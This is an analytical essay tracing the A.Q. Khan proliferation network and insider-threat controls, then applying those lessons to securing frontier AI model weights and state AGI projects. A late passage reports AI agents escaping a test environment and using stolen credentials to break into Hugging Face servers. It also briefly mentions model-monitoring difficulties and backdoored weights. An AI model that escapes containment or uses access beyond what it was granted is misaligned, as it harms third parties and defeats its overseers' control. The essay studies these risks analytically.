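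Archived copies of a police report rescued the prosecution of the Tinners. In 2006 the federal police copied their report on the family and asked the prosecutors' office whether it wanted a set. Somebody in the administration accepted without telling the prosecutor in charge, and the copies went into an archive. The Swiss Parliament's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010) recounts that he found them on 16 December 2008, in 39 binders. Officials then forbade the prosecutors to tell the magistrate investigating the case. He learned of the find when the public did, on 1 April 2009, and received 24 of the binders five weeks later. The rest dealt with enrichment and weapon design. Swissinfo reported that the government ordered the quick destruction of the sensitive material among these copies as well.

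More copies survived in court archives and with foreign governments, and by 2012 the prosecutors had a case again. The Tinners pleaded guilty to knowingly helping Libya's weapons programme from the late 1990s to June 2003. Urs and Marco were sentenced to the time they had already served, and their father, Friedrich, received a suspended sentence. The three judges in Bellinzona accepted the plea bargain with open reluctance and remarked that the penalties were about a fifth of the maximum. They were least happy that Friedrich, whom they regarded as the ringleader, got the lightest sentence. But a full trial might well have collapsed without the shredded evidence.

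The judges gave the family little credit for its work with the CIA, because the Tinners would not say what that work was. Friedrich did tell the court about a million-dollar contract, dated 18 June 2003, with a CIA front company called Big Black River Technologies. His answers suggested that the collaboration began only then, but unnamed officials had told The New York Times that it began three years earlier. If the officials were right, family members pleaded guilty partly to work they had done as informers. The judges thought the Tinners had cooperated mainly out of fear, and because Tahir was slow to pay them.

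The court's figures cast doubt on Albright and Rietz's conclusion that the verdict sends a strong message of deterrence. The judges presented evidence that the Tinners had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, nearly all of it from Tahir. The three men spent a combined 96 months in custody, so they received about 270,000 francs for each month in custody. Much of the money must have gone on making the goods, but nobody knows how much because the accounts were among the papers the government destroyed.

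### Seniority and trust

Better vetting, the obvious remedy for insider threats, would have made little difference to Khan. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures from armies, banks, intelligence agencies and bodyguard units as warnings for the managers of nuclear sites. A recurring mistake is the halo effect, in which managers assume that an employee they like must also be trustworthy. In 1984, after the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her residence. She refused because it would have damaged her reputation as a secular leader. Two of the guards, including her favourite, shot her that October.

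Screening constrains junior staff most. Security officers vet a young technician before he gets a pass, and they can turn him away if his answers are inconsistent. A laboratory director passed those checks long ago, and he may have appointed the people who would carry out the next one. Two of Bunn and Sagan's cases involve senior officials. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia from a senior post in the FBI's counterintelligence branch, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone suspected him. John Deutch kept highly sensitive secrets on a computer connected to the internet while he was director of the CIA. Khan had a comparable advantage in 2000, when somebody apparently warned him that officers were about to search the aircraft bound for North Korea.

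Khan's superiors had been receiving warnings about him since 1989. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 per cent of the culprits had already worried a supervisor or colleague. They also describe a US Army habit called "packaged for export", in which officers write good reviews of a bad subordinate so that another command will take him. Major Nidal Hasan moved to Fort Hood in Texas with only positive reviews, despite having made alarming remarks for years, and killed thirteen people there in 2009. In 2001 Musharraf treated Khan in an uncomfortably similar way, giving him a banquet, a speech of praise and the rank of minister.

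A control can stop an insider like Khan only if it works without his cooperation and someone with enough authority is willing to act on what it reveals.

### Pakistan's new command

Pakistan's main reform came before the scandal. In February 2000, Musharraf's government set up the National Command Authority, a committee of political and military leaders that decides nuclear weapons policy. Its permanent military secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, took over supervision of KRL and the other weapons laboratories. The laboratories had previously answered to almost nobody, and KRL had the least oversight.

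The new system did not stop the transfers to Libya, which received two sample P-2s seven months after the system began and the warhead papers nearly two years after. It did help to remove Khan, who refused to explain a flight that the new travel rules required him to declare. But removing him from KRL took thirteen months, and afterwards the system left him with his contacts and his copies of the drawings. The Division had authority over the laboratory, but by then the trade had moved to Dubai and Malaysia.

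The Strategic Plans Division's powers over the laboratories have since grown. Its own security force now guards them, and it oversees their budgets, stores and foreign travel. This change would have hindered Khan most, because his surplus P-1 centrifuges left a store he controlled, past guards who owed him their jobs. A director who tried the same today would need help from people who answer to somebody else, though he might still get it, because insiders do conspire. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, in which about a tenth of the crimes involved several insiders and guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts.

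The personnel reliability programme is a weaker safeguard against someone like Khan. The Division and the intelligence agencies periodically check the family, finances, politics and religious views of people in sensitive posts. These checks could well catch someone like Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, the retired scientist who met bin Laden, if he were still in service. But Khan was not an extremist, and a check of his finances would have revealed only what the government already knew in 2000, when it chose not to try him.

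Parliament passed an export control law in September 2004. It bans the unlicensed export of goods and technology for nuclear and biological weapons, applies to Pakistanis at home and abroad, and carries up to fourteen years in prison. Its terms would have covered nearly everything Khan did, including the business he ran from Dubai after losing his laboratory. But Pakistan could already have prosecuted him under its Official Secrets Act for giving away centrifuge drawings. Musharraf chose to pardon him, and a president could do the same for someone convicted under the new law. The law is likely to be more useful against traders and middle-ranking staff, whom a president would be unlikely to pardon.

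All this leaves the army supervising itself. General Khalid Kidwai ran the Division from its foundation until 2013, a long time for one person to hold the post, though there is no sign that he abused it. In November 2025 a constitutional amendment created a commander of the National Strategic Command, an army officer appointed by the prime minister on the army chief's recommendation. A single chain of command should prevent the confusion of the 1990s, when a president, a prime minister and an army chief could each disclaim responsibility for Khan, but it also leaves fewer people outside the army able to notice a problem. The same amendment gave five-star officers lifelong immunity from prosecution, a kind of protection that Khan had only through his fame.

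### Resolution 1540

Twelve weeks after Khan's broadcast, on 28 April 2004, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It obliges every member state to outlaw the acquisition and transfer of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by "non-state actors", and to maintain proper accounting, security, border checks and export controls for related materials. Earlier export rules bound only the countries that had agreed to them, which did not include the country where SCOPE had operated.

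The resolution deals fairly well with the later part of Khan's trade. The United Arab Emirates introduced export controls in 2007 and Malaysia passed a Strategic Trade Act in 2010, so the network would now be breaking the law in the two countries where it had felt safest. It might still escape notice, because SCOPE's aluminium was on no export list and an official reading the papers today would have to doubt a plausible story about oil and gas to catch it.

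The resolution has little force against a director selling from his own stores. A committee of the Council collects reports from governments on what they have done, but it cannot inspect a laboratory or punish a state. The resolution also leaves a gap by defining a non-state actor as someone who is not acting under the lawful authority of any state. Khan fits that definition if he deceived his government. If a general with the power to do so had approved the sale to North Korea, it would have been a deal between two states. Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was not bound by the treaty's ban on nuclear-armed members helping others get the bomb.

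### The Proliferation Security Initiative and the BBC China

President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative on 31 May 2003. Governments that join it promise to help one another stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and the materials for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* explains that the initiative has no secretariat and creates no new legal powers, so members act under their existing laws. It began with eleven countries and had 105 by June 2018.

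American officials soon claimed the interception of the BBC China as the initiative's great success. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said in February 2004 that the initiative had "proven its worth" by stopping the shipment. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation at the time of the operation, contradicted her. He told Boese (2005), in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, that the operation was "separate" and grew out of the earlier effort to uncover Khan's network. A foreign official who knew the operation agreed, saying it was in the spirit of the initiative but not part of it.

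Within days, Rice retreated to calling the initiative a "framework for action" for the seizure. A State Department spokesman said that other efforts had also contributed. Stephen Rademaker, another assistant secretary of state, said it was impossible to decide whether any given seizure belonged to the initiative, and that it did not matter. But according to Arms Control Today's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*, Robert Joseph, who had helped design the initiative, still implied the earlier claim in a later newspaper article.

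Wolf's argument is stronger, and Tenet agreed with him. The initiative was four months old, and Germany had already intercepted a shipment without it. In April 2003 the German authorities had a ship bound for North Korea stopped at the Suez Canal, and its cargo included steel tubes with the exact dimensions of the G-2's outer casing. The people who supplied the container numbers gave the decisive help at Taranto. The initiative may have made it a little easier to ask Berlin and Rome for help.

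The Proliferation Security Initiative has probably been more useful since Liberia and Panama, the two countries with the most foreign ships on their registers, agreed to faster procedures for American boarding parties. These procedures help against a network that moves its goods by sea, as Khan's did for Libya, but they would not have stopped the centrifuges that Khan, as director of KRL, sent to North Korea on flights connected with the state.

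### How Pakistan's controls look in 2026

No one has shown that centrifuge technology has left Pakistan's laboratories since 2004. This is good evidence that the new controls work, but it is weaker than it seems, because outsiders took two years to learn of the first sale to Iran and much longer to believe it.

Recent complaints concern what Pakistan buys. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to more than a dozen Pakistani companies, accusing some of supplying nuclear activities that are closed to inspectors and others of supplying the missile programme. Pakistan's Foreign Office called the measure biased and said Washington had offered no evidence. The Wisconsin Project has also traced Pakistani trading companies that supply both KRL and the PAEC. Secretly importing goods for its own weapons is different from selling weapons technology, and Pakistan broke no treaty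 by doing so. But Khan built his export business out of the same kind of secret purchasing organisation. Outsiders can't tell whether the Strategic Plans Division checks these traders as closely as it checks the laboratories, though this matters more than most of the reforms.

Critics also say that Khan's legacy has left Pakistan with a "trust deficit". The phrase comes from *Pakistan's nuclear programme legacy sparks concerns over safety, transparency* (2026), in which the Indian news agency IANS relays an article from the Greek City Times. The article calls for fuller public reporting on safety, more openness to international peer review and a clearer line between civil and military work. These are sensible requests, but neither report gives an example of anything that has leaked since Khan's day.

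Daniel Salisbury, writing for RUSI, thinks a future network is more likely to come from North Korea, which has already exported a reactor to Syria. Its leaders would almost certainly approve such sales themselves, so controls on insiders, which protect a government only against its own staff, would not prevent them.

Pakistan answers its critics by pointing to its work with the IAEA. From 23 to 26 November 2026 it hosted the agency's network of nuclear security training centres, with participants from 49 countries, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan reaffirms commitment to global nuclear security cooperation* (2026). The chairman of the PAEC spoke of "further deepening" the cooperation, and a senior IAEA official praised Pakistan's long partnership with the agency. The praise, which is probably deserved, was for training and sharing expertise. The visitors saw a training centre,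 the civilian regulator's offices and an engineering institute. Their programme did not include Kahuta, where the IAEA has no right to inspect the centrifuges.

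## What the case shows about insiders and frontier AI

Some American advisers want their government to run, or at least guard, the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Pakistan kept its centrifuges in a state laboratory under army guard, and Khan still supplied them to Iran, Libya and North Korea. This is some evidence that a government could also fail to keep AI secrets.

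### Model weights and the proposals for a state project

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. A developer sets them by running tens of thousands of specialised chips for months on an enormous quantity of text. The weights are stored as computer files, and whoever copies the files has the model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that a thief could then remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They worry most about terrorists using a model to make a biological weapon, so they think publishing the weights might do far more harm than losing them to a rival superpower.

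In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans at every mental task. It was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations that year, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The commission mainly wanted to win a race with China. Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose the idea. They imagine the government using emergency powers to send chips to a desert compound, which China could watch by satellite and would probably sabotage.

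*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, compares one merged project with several competing ones. Forethought could not tell whether merging the projects would make model weights harder to steal overall. It tentatively concluded that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would give too few people too much power. The government could instead leave the work with several companies and provide their security or set strict standards for it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers AGI built jointly by several governments, although the group does not plan to continue most of that work.

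### Would a state project leak less?

People who expect a state project to leak less assume that a single site has fewer ways in than the offices and data centres of several companies. They assume that a government can guard it better than a company can, because it can vet staff closely, call on its intelligence services and imprison people who break secrecy laws. They also assume that the project's leaders will have to follow the same rules as everyone else, and that the government will want to keep the secret.

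Kahuta supports the assumption about a single site, at least against outsiders. Foreign intelligence services found the laboratory very hard to penetrate and learned most about Khan's trade after it had moved abroad. In 2003 the CIA showed Musharraf blueprints it had stolen from Khan, who had made his country's secrets easier to steal by carrying them out past the guards.

Keeping the models at a single site can also be safer than spreading them across several. Suppose that five companies hold equally dangerous models and that each has a 2 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. A state project with a 5 per cent risk would then be safer, even though each company guards its weights better.

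But this assumes that the risk depends on the number of sites, and Forethought points out that some of it depends on the number of people. If the state project employed everyone who would have worked for the five companies and gave them all the same access, the danger from insiders would hardly change. A single project would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready.

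The project's director is a separate problem. Nobody outside Khan Research Laboratories audited it for 23 years, and the officers who guarded it reported to Khan. The head of a merged AI project could have similar freedom, with access to the best model in the country. Five companies would have five such people, any of whom could cause a disaster, and merging their projects would leave only one. But that person would be much harder to check unless someone independent of the director controlled the guards and the records of who has copied what. Pakistan has since given those powers to the Strategic Plans Division, and a government could set up a similar arrangement for an AI project from the start. Khan's sales are therefore a strong argument against a self-governing laboratory and a weaker one against state custody in general.

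Vetting is less reliable than the commission's comparison might suggest. Klaus Fuchs spied on the original Manhattan Project after passing British vetting. Strict vetting would also exclude many researchers from an AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and think that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Forcing them out would send talented people abroad. They consider it "implausible" to keep the secrets of AI from a superpower, and propose security good enough to stop terrorists and insiders with ideological motives. A rule against foreign staff might have kept Khan out of the Dutch centrifuge programme, but it would not have excluded him from Kahuta, where he was a citizen and a national hero.

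Secrecy laws deter people only if a government is willing to enforce them. A trial of Khan would have exposed Pakistan's own secrets, and a government with a classified AI project might have the same reason to settle a theft quietly. A government might also let the technology out deliberately. At least one very senior Pakistani officer probably tolerated or approved the dealings with North Korea, and the United States gave Britain its centrifuge technology in 1960. An American president could share a model with an ally, whose staff could then leak it too.

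### What the Dutch theft implies about companies

Khan's theft in the Netherlands is an equally strong argument against leaving secrets with companies. His employer, FDO, left him alone with the German designs because it needed a translator, and according to Frits Veerman, one of its directors later advised burning an incriminating letter from Khan. A company under pressure to finish a job will be tempted to give access to whoever is useful, and a company that discovers a theft may try to hide it.

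FDO shared the job of guarding the designs with the Dutch government, whose officials had vetted Khan. This resembled the proposal that private companies keep frontier AI while a government handles security. The Dutch arrangement failed partly because two ministries divided the responsibility. An American version would need a single agency in charge of both vetting and protection.

The theft is also a warning for joint projects between governments. Urenco was a British, German and Dutch project, and Khan got his best opportunity because the Dutch partner needed German documents translated into Dutch. Partners in an international AI project would also have to share secrets, and each would depend on the others' vetting. They would need fewer translators, though, because AI models can now translate the documents.

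### Two accusations against AI engineers

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019, is the best-documented insider in the AI industry. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he discussed a senior post at one Chinese company and then began setting up another. He promised potential investors a supercomputer based on a modified version of Google's. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

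In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer had argued that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had applied for a government talent scheme in Shanghai and promised to help China catch up in computing power, but only in late 2023, months after he had finished uploading the files.

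The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each remaining count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

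Prosecutors faced the same obstacle with Ding as with Khan's suppliers, because the heavier charge required proof of what the accused knew or intended. An engineer who takes secrets from a defence contractor may fare worse. Chenguang Gong received a 46-month sentence after pleading guilty to one count of trade secret theft. He had transferred more than 3,600 files from a private firm developing missile-warning technology for the American government. Two cases before different judges prove little, but they suggest that a company doing secret work for the state may get some of the protection of state custody without giving up control of the project.

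Like Khan in Amsterdam, Ding was an engineer who copied a foreign employer's designs and hoped for a senior position at home. Bhutto later gave Khan a laboratory and almost unlimited money, while Ding had a new company and some possible investors. No one has shown that Ding built anything from the files.

The second case has not come to trial. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, after the company found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026) reports that executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and business opportunities. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a court kept the engineer in custody after prosecutors cited his "considerable resources and ties to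 Saudi Arabia". If the accusation is true, even perfect protection of the model weights would not have stopped him, because he was after conversations.

Neither man ran the organisation he is accused of betraying, and neither is accused of taking a model's weights. Companies may be better at catching ordinary engineers than at catching their own leaders, for the same reasons that vetting constrains junior staff most, and nobody knows how many thefts companies have missed.

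### Leak or legitimate disclosure at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports their replies. Korbak said the company had told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

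OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident it revealed in July. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a swarm of the company's AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

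Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email, but that the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied telling a news site about difficulties in monitoring one of OpenAI's models, and said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and described a pattern of violations, but had not publicly specified the violations by 9 October.

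If Korbak told METR only what his job allowed, he broke no rules. If he went further to give investigators the full facts, he was closer to a whistle-blower than to a thief. OpenAI may have evidence of something worse. An outsider can't tell without seeing the messages and the company's rules, and each side has an interest in its own version.

Such disputes can last a long time. A Dutch authority found only after 42 years that Veerman's reports had probably contributed to his dismissal from FDO. OpenAI's case would be easier to settle if an independent body could read the records now. Independent review would matter even more if the government shared information about dismissed AI staff who pose a high security risk, as Hendrycks and his co-authors propose. Sharing it might stop a thief from moving to another company, but it could also end a whistle-blower's career on the word of the employer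 he had complained about.

A classified state project would probably handle such a dispute worse. The three researchers could publish their letter within days and keep arguing in public, while staff with security clearances might go to prison for doing the same. Forethought argues that a merged project would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Pakistan had such people at its Atomic Energy Commission, but their feud with Khan made their complaints easy to ignore. Competing AI companies' complaints about one another might be easy to ignore for the same reason.

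The Hugging Face break-in also involved insiders that Khan's case doesn't cover, because they were software agents. OpenAI itself was running them, and they went beyond the access it had given them. Background checks don't work on software, but an AI company can still limit what each agent can reach and have someone independent check the logs.

### Where weights differ from centrifuges

Khan had to ship a centrifuge to give it away, but someone who copies an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so no inventory check would reveal the theft.

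| What the insider takes | Can he copy it? | What the recipient still needs | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges and parts | No | Uranium gas and skilled operators | Decades |
| Warhead papers | Yes | Enriched uranium and weapon makers | Decades |
| Google's chip and data-centre files | Yes | Chip makers, engineers and a great deal of money | Perhaps years |
| Model weights | Yes | Chips to run the model on | Months for a rival, longer for a terrorist |

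Khan's warhead papers are the closest nuclear parallel to an AI model's weights. The IAEA warned in 2008 that the network's electronic files allowed "easier use and dissemination", which it found especially disturbing for weapon designs. Copies of the Tinners' files survived after the Swiss government ordered them destroyed. Similarly, if a model leaked, nobody could be sure of recovering every copy.

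Watching a thief in the hope of finding his associates is much riskier when he is stealing model weights. American and British officials could watch Khan's network for three and a half years partly because centrifuge parts had to travel by sea, and an incomplete set was of little use. A buyer of weights gets everything at once, with no shipment to intercept. An agency that learned of an insider copying weights would usually have to act immediately, even if some of his accomplices escaped.

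Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that companies could announce that their model weights contain hidden backdoors, so that a thief would be afraid to rely on a stolen copy. The CIA did something similar when it supplied Khan's customers with faulty equipment. But a thief with enough time could test the copy, and a false announcement would stop working once someone had used stolen weights without trouble.

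Using stolen weights also takes less skill than using Khan's drawings did. Libya's technicians struggled even with ready-made centrifuges because they lacked tacit knowledge. Much of the skill that goes into an AI model is already in the weights, and a stolen copy performs as well as the original. The thief needs people who can run a large model, but many engineers have learned to do this with public weights. Ding's files were more like Khan's drawings, because anyone using them would still have had to build the machines.

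Someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare chips to enriched uranium, since computing power limits what a group can do with AI much as uranium limits how many bombs a state can make. The comparison works quite well for training a new model, but running a single copy of a finished one takes far fewer chips. Chips, unlike weapons-grade uranium, are also sold openly and rented out by data centres. A shortage of chips would limit a state that wanted to run millions of copies, but it might not stop a small group planning one attack.

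Governments trying to control chips face the same trick Khan's traders used in Dubai. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe how a company in Singapore might buy chips under a valid licence and send them on to China. They propose more inspections of buyers' premises, and chips that report their location and stop working unless the supplier renews permission. Libya's centrifuges could not be disabled this way. If the feature proved hard to remove, controls on chips could work better than controls on aluminium tubes did, although it would not affect chips that people already own.

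The biggest difference in the defenders' favour is how quickly stolen material goes out of date. In 2000 Libya was still ordering centrifuges derived from designs Khan had copied by 1975. AI companies replace their best models within months, and other developers soon publish weights that come close to them. A single theft would therefore give a rival state only a short-lived advantage. To keep up by stealing, it would need an insider who kept copying, and each new theft would be another chance to catch him.

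An out-of-date model can still be dangerous, however. Khan first sold P-1 centrifuges that Pakistan no longer needed, and he could take them partly because nobody was keeping count. Companies may also be tempted to guard a retired model less carefully than their latest one, even though the older model might be enough to help a terrorist make a pathogen.

How much a theft matters depends on what other developers publish. If anyone can download an equally capable model six months later, good security delays the danger by six months, which governments could use to prepare. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree never to allow the release of models with the skills of an expert virologist. If governments kept such an agreement, stolen weights would stay valuable for years, as Khan's drawings did, and companies or states with such weights would have to guard them for that long.
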